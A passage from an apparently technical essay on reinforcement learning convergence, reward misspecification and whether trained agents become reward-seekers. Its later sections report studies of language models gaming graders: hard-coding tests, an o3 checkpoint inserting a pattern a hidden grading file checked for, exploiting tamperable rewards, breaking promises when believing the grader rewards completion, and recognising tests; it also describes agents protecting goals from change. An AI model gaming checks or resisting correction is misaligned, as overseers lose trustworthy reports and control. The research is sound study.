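Other work gives guarantees on how often an agent must ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that an agent with a mentor can make the total chance of catastrophe over a run tend to zero as runs get longer. Earlier bounds covered only the average chance per step, and an average of 1 in 1,000 over a million steps still means 1,000 expected catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds ordinary reward to the goal. Its algorithm mostly follows a standard learning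 method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions from online learning, its average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks both tend to zero.

### One long run and the average of many

Irreversible events also make the average reward over many runs differ from the average over one long run, whereas the two are equal in simpler environments. The expected reward is an average over many hypothetical runs, but a deployed agent has only one. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call a reward process ergodic if these two averages are equal.

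One example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, but a robot that always goes through the crowd survives only about 100 trips on average.

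Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. If we count each trip's points at its start, the direct route is worth about 851 at γ = 0.99 and the safe route 439, so value iteration converges to the direct route. At γ = 0.9999, the safe route is worth about 40,000 and the direct route 8,100. The operator is a contraction in both cases, but γ determines whether the resulting policy eventually loses the robot. Baumann and colleagues describe the relationship between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

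The averages can also differ when there is no single disaster. In the second example, an agent starts with 100 and repeatedly bets on a fair coin, gaining 50% of its stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If it stakes everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round and reaches about 13,000 after 100 rounds, but a few very large outcomes account for this high mean. One win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, so its median wealth after 100 rounds is about 0.5.

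Value iteration for this game, with wealth as the state, diverges at γ = 0.99 because expected wealth grows faster than the discount shrinks it. At γ = 0.95, the Bellman operator is a contraction with factor 0.9975 in a sup norm weighted by wealth, so value iteration converges. The optimal policy is then to stake everything each round, which ruins almost every individual run. Staking a quarter of wealth each round maximises long-run growth and gives a median wealth of about 186 after 100 rounds.

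Baumann and colleagues prove that the averages agree in the long run if the environment is finite and the agent's policy leads from every starting state into the same group of recurring states, without cycling through them with a fixed period. For other cases, they review methods that optimise the growth of a single run, for instance by training on changes in a transformed return. Agents trained with these methods learned to win the coin game, but researchers have tested the methods only in fairly simple environments.

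### When other agents learn too

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Shapley's operator contracts because small changes in the payoffs have only small effects on what a player can guarantee. This no longer holds when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

For example, suppose player 1 chooses between A, which pays 0.01, and B, which pays 0. Player 2 has no choice to make but receives 10 if player 1 picks A and nothing otherwise. The only equilibrium gives player 2 a value of 10. If A's payoff to player 1 falls to −0.01, player 1 switches to B and player 2's value drops to 0. A change of 0.02 in one player's payoff has changed the other's value by 10. In a game with several stages, these payoffs include estimates of later values, so a tiny error in one player's estimates can cause a large error in the other's. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because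 when one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other. General games may also have several equilibria, so an operator needs a rule for choosing among them, which can add further jumps.

A similar jump occurs in mean-field games, which model a very large population of similar agents, each responding to the behaviour of the population as a whole. The natural iteration computes the best response to the current population, lets everyone adopt it and repeats. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and the first road's advantage over the second is 1.4 − 2m when a share m of drivers takes it. At equilibrium, 70% take the first road. But if nobody takes it, the best response is for everyone to switch to it, and once they have, the best response is for everyone to leave, so the iteration alternates between 0 and 100% forever.

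Entropy regularisation smooths the response by rewarding drivers for choosing at random. With a regularisation strength of τ, the next share is

m′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(1.4 − 2m)/τ)).

The slope of this map never exceeds 1/(2τ) in absolute value, so the map is a contraction whenever τ is above 0.5. At τ = 1, the contraction factor is at most 0.5, and the share converges to about 57% from any starting point. Regularisation restores the contraction but also moves the equilibrium away from 70%. As τ grows, the share approaches 50%, whatever the roads are like.

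Cui and Koeppl use entropy regularisation in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) covers games without discounting and uses contractions in the span seminorm, under which two value tables that differ only by a constant have distance zero.

An agent can also treat the other learners as part of its environment. That environment then changes as the others update their policies, and the tracking bound applies only if they do so slowly. Kara and Yüksel leave open whether an equilibrium exists when several agents each learn their own approximate Q-functions in this way.

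### A world larger than the agent

Continual reinforcement learning gives up convergence as a goal. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as any rule that chooses actions using its whole history. It treats learning as switching, in response to experience, between members of a chosen set of simpler agents called the basis, such as all the policies that a certain neural network can represent. A continual learning agent never stops switching, and a problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

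To illustrate the definition, Abel, Precup and colleagues tested two versions of Q-learning in an environment that switches at random among ten MDPs, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. One version kept a constant step size of 0.1, and the other reduced its step size to zero. The version with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs. With a step size of 0.1, 44 updates towards a new target remove 99% of a table entry's error, while 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.00001 remove only 1%.

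Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, the set of policies we describe it as switching between. A program that works out which of the ten MDPs is active and then uses the right policy keeps switching policies, but we can also describe it as one fixed rule that takes recent history into account. Abel, Precup and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, every continual problem is no longer continual under some other basis. They argue that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies a designer can use. Choosing a basis resembles choosing the space in a contraction argument, since a network's weights may keep changing while the learning rule that updates them stays the same.

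*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field's usual view of learning is too narrow. Researchers tend to design agents that find a solution and then stop, partly because every finite MDP has an optimal fixed policy. The paper proposes treating learning as endless adaptation instead. It leaves open how to measure progress when there is no solution to approach, and whether standard measures such as regret would still apply.

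One reason to expect endless adaptation is the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any agent to represent fully. Even if the world's rules never change, they may seem to change to an agent that can store only part of them. Most earlier work imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computation by hand. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit by placing the agent inside its environment as a finite part of a larger computation, so the agent is always smaller than the world that runs it, however much capacity it has. The paper's example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules but can simulate any computer.

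They prove that an agent of this kind is suboptimal if it stops learning, but only for an objective they call interactivity. In theory, interactivity is high if an agent's future behaviour is complex by itself but simple given its past. In practice, they measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a frozen copy. An agent that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero, so much of the conclusion is built into the objective. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary rewards. If one button always gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0, pressing that button forever is optimal in a world of any size.

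In the experiments, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, but networks with ReLU units, which are far more common in practice, did not. A standard network may therefore fail to keep adapting even when its environment requires it.

Convergence on a fixed task is still a useful minimum test. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* itself counts solving a specific problem as an important special case. A fixed task is the case δ = 0, where the tracking bound δ/(1 − q) is zero. If a method's estimates can diverge even then, as those of linear Q-learning can, there is little reason to trust it when the task changes. The test should require only that a method's fluctuations around the solution shrink as its step size does, because a method needs a constant step size to follow changes, and a constant step size keeps it from settling exactly. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that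 a method will do well when the task changes. The version of Q-learning that lost in the switching environment is the one with a convergence proof for each of the ten MDPs.

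## What the limit says about an agent's behaviour

When reinforcement learning converges to the optimal policy, that policy is optimal for the reward the designers wrote, which may not be the reward they intended. If the two rewards differ only slightly, the contraction argument bounds how much worse the policy can be than the best policy for the intended reward.

### How far a mistaken reward moves the limit

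If the written reward differs from the intended one by at most ε for every state and action, the two Bellman operators give results at most ε apart when applied to the same table. By the perturbation bound from the first section, the two optimal value functions are then at most ε/(1 − γ) apart. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can shift values by up to 1.

The shift is harmless if it affects every action equally. Adding 0.01 to every reward raises every value by 1 and changes no decision. But suppose an agent chooses between two jobs that last forever. One earns 0.5 per step and is worth 50, while the other earns 0.495 and is worth 49.5. If the written reward overstates the second job by 0.01 per step, that job appears to be worth 50.5, and the agent takes it.

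In general, any policy's value under the written reward is within ε/(1 − γ) of its value under the intended one. The written reward can understate the best policy's value by up to that amount and overstate the learned policy's value by as much. Under the intended reward, the learned policy's value is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best policy's. For these numbers, that bound is 2.

In the earlier machine example, with γ = 0.9, suppose that a faulty meter records a reward of 1.8 instead of 1 whenever a worn machine runs. Starting from a worn machine, never repairing then appears to be worth 1.8/0.1 = 18, which is more than the 17.24 from repairing. Q-learning converges to the policy of never repairing, which is actually worth 10. More data won't correct this, because the meter makes the same error every time.

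The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ(s) is any bounded number chosen for each state, does not change which policies are optimal. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which no action can affect. With Φ = 100 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one, the reward for a repair rises from −2 to 88, yet repairing a worn machine is still worth exactly 17.24. This change of 90 did far less harm than an error of 0.8 in the wrong place.

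### Exploited rewards and misgeneralised goals

Written rewards can also be badly wrong in a few places. A checker that runs ten tests on a piece of code gives full reward both to code that works and to code that only recognises those ten tests. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely hard-code test cases and train on test data to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) documents a case from a training run of OpenAI's o3. An intermediate version of the model added a string-parsing pattern unrelated to the task to its code, because a hidden grading file in its working environment checked for that pattern.

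Reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models trained in four environments with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed proxy metric and a reward the model could tamper with, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. If the optimal policy for the written reward includes an exploit, a convergence theorem guarantees that a program meeting its conditions will eventually learn it.

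An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which an agent in a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin, which during training was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which worked as well in training as seeking the coin. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right and ignored it.

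A linear model with two weights shows why training may leave it undetermined which of the two goals the agent learns. Let x₁ be 1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left. Let x₂ be 1 for a move towards the coin and −1 for a move away from it. The agent estimates the value of a move as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct value is x₂. In training the coin is always on the right, so x₁ = x₂, and every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference never changes. The training map therefore has a multiplier of exactly 1 along the direction (1, −1), and the limit depends on the starting weights.

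| Starting weights | Final weights | Value of moving right, coin on the right | Value of moving right, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.8 |

When the coin is on the left, the first agent runs away from it and the second runs towards it. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't cover this case because neither agent visits states with the coin on the left during training. Training on levels with the coin in different places would remove the ambiguity.

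### An update that follows no objective

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy directly, without first learning a table of optimal values. The policy-gradient theorem gives the direction in which the expected discounted return rises fastest. It is the expected sum, over all steps t of an episode, of

γᵗ · ψ(sₜ, aₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ),

where ψ is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, and Q is the discounted return to expect from that step on. Most implementations leave out the factor γᵗ, so decisions late in an episode count as much as early ones. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight original papers pointed this out.

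Without the factor, the update need not be the gradient of any function. In Nota and Thomas's proof, an agent makes two choices in a row and gets a reward of 1 only if both are right. It chooses correctly with probability σ(θ₁) the first time and σ(θ₂) the second, where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The expected update is

γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) for θ₁, and σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) for θ₂.

When γ is below 1, these cannot be the two partial derivatives of one smooth function. Differentiating the first by θ₂ gives γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and differentiating the second by θ₁ gives σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), but for a smooth function the two results would be equal.

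An update that is not a gradient can still have a useful limit. Nota and Thomas point out that linear temporal-difference learning doesn't follow a gradient either, yet it converges on data from the policy it evaluates. The proof of convergence uses a contraction, and policy-gradient updates that drop the discount factor from the state distribution have no comparable guarantee. In Nota and Thomas's second counterexample, the agent makes two choices and takes action 1 with the same probability p each time.

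| | Reward for the first choice | Reward for the second choice | Later reward from the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −2 | 100 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 2 | −100 |

Always taking action 1 earns 99 in total, and always taking action 2 earns −99. Action 1 is also better for a short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, because it earns more at the first step. But when γ = 0 and the factor γᵗ is missing, the update adds terms for the immediate reward at both steps. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p), so the total is −2p(1 − p). This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy converges to always taking action 2, which is the worst policy for both total reward and first-step reward. The correct gradient would leave out the second term and lead to action 1.

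In this example, the parameter has no finite fixed point and tends to minus infinity while the policy converges. Retraining on performative data could also settle at the worst available model, but that was caused by a real feedback effect, whereas the cause here is an omitted factor.

Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and report that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 if episodes are long enough. Their theorem doesn't automatically apply to complete algorithms. For example, PPO, a common method for training language models, takes several steps on a fixed batch of data, and SAC, another standard method, adds an entropy term and reuses old data. Methods that omit the factor have worked well in practice, and exactly why is still an open question.

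### Do convergence theorems predict agents that seek reward?

An agent that maximises reward in every possible state would take control of its own reward signal if it could. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that convergence theorems give no reason to expect trained agents to tend towards this behaviour, and the question has been in dispute since. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

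Turner asks what value iteration would imply for a person if a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding. The drug's high value would spread backwards from state to state until the person set off to get it. But a learning agent has to try the drug before the reward can affect its estimates, and an agent that tried everything would soon die (the previous section described a theorem on such irreversible exploration). Real agents won't explore this way, so Turner concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little".

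In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of finding and moving rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it has never been rewarded for trying to press the button. It may have a reason not to, since pressing the button could make it stop caring about rubbish. An agent could also protect a bad goal by avoiding rewards that would change it.

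He also answers the argument that training selects for agents with high reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans mostly don't try to maximise the number of their descendants.

Paul Christiano replies in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward and task completion rarely match perfectly. Once a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded should score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of training on human ratings, where an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

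In a simple model, an agent sometimes aims at the task and sometimes at the reward, and each round of training multiplies the odds that it aims at the reward by e^Δ, where Δ is that strategy's advantage in average reward. If the agent starts by aiming at the reward one time in a million and Δ is 0.01, that strategy becomes the more common one after about 1,380 rounds. If Δ is 0.0001, it takes about 138,000 rounds. If Δ is zero, the share stays at one in a million, and if the agent never aims at the reward at the start, the share stays at zero however large the advantage would be.

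Christiano's argument therefore requires a flawed reward and an agent that at least occasionally reasons about reward. Turner's argument holds if that reasoning never starts, or if training ends before it spreads. Convergence theorems can't settle which argument applies because they assume that every action recurs forever, which rules out both of Turner's conditions. In the comments, Steve Byrnes adds that an agent which has already acquired another goal may steer away from experiences that would change that goal. Richard Ngo points out that incomplete exploration can have the same effect without the agent intending it.

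Other critics object that the training algorithm doesn't determine how the trained policy makes decisions. In 2023 Turner restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which update a policy without building a model of the environment. But a network trained this way may learn to model its environment and plan. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is a 2% chance before each pull that the levers swap roles. After a long winning streak, the best rule is to switch levers after three failures in a row. A network that remembers its recent rewards can learn this rule and then adapt when the levers swap, without further changes to its weights. A network with no memory keeps pulling the same lever until further training changes it.

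The lever example shows that we can't generally infer that a policy ignores reward because the algorithm that trained it is model-free. It doesn't show that the network would prefer reward to the task, since the task in this game is to collect reward. Turner allowed for two relevant exceptions. He had not analysed language models that learn about the world before reinforcement learning begins, and he accepted that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward more than any habit specific to one task.

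### Measuring reward-seeking

Both exceptions apply to current language models. A model that does what its grader rewards and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. A fixed-point theorem can't distinguish them either, because two policies that choose the same actions in every state of an MDP are the same point in the space. Højmark and colleagues distinguish them by changing what the model believes about its grader.

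Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's stated that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model could succeed only by breaking an explicit promise. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

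| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions came from a reinforcement-learning run for capabilities, without safety training. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did at 87%. Most of its gap therefore came from breaking its promise less often when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty depended heavily on that belief.

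The effect also appeared in matters of no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to documents. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

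This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to reward, at least for these models and tasks, but it doesn't establish that they value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which beliefs about the grader guide behaviour, so a model that pleases its grader only to protect another goal would also meet the definition. Models can also distort the measurement. In some transcripts, the model recognised the conflict as a test and chose the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

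The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

The variety of training tasks may influence an agent's behaviour. If 10,000 updates cover 100 tasks equally, a habit that helps with only one task gets about 100 useful updates, while a strategy that helps with every task can benefit from all 10,000. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Apollo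 Research considers identifying these pressures crucial so that developers can address the root causes of misaligned traits. Unlike convergence theorems, which describe what training approaches if it runs forever, this framework concerns how traits spread in a run of limited length.

Varied training environments can therefore correct one kind of failure but not the other. They can correct an agent that runs to the right instead of collecting the coin, because that agent loses reward when the coin moves. A reward-seeking agent that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward in every new environment, so training doesn't correct it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training favours about equally, and that some techniques may make training favour the intended motivation nearly as much.
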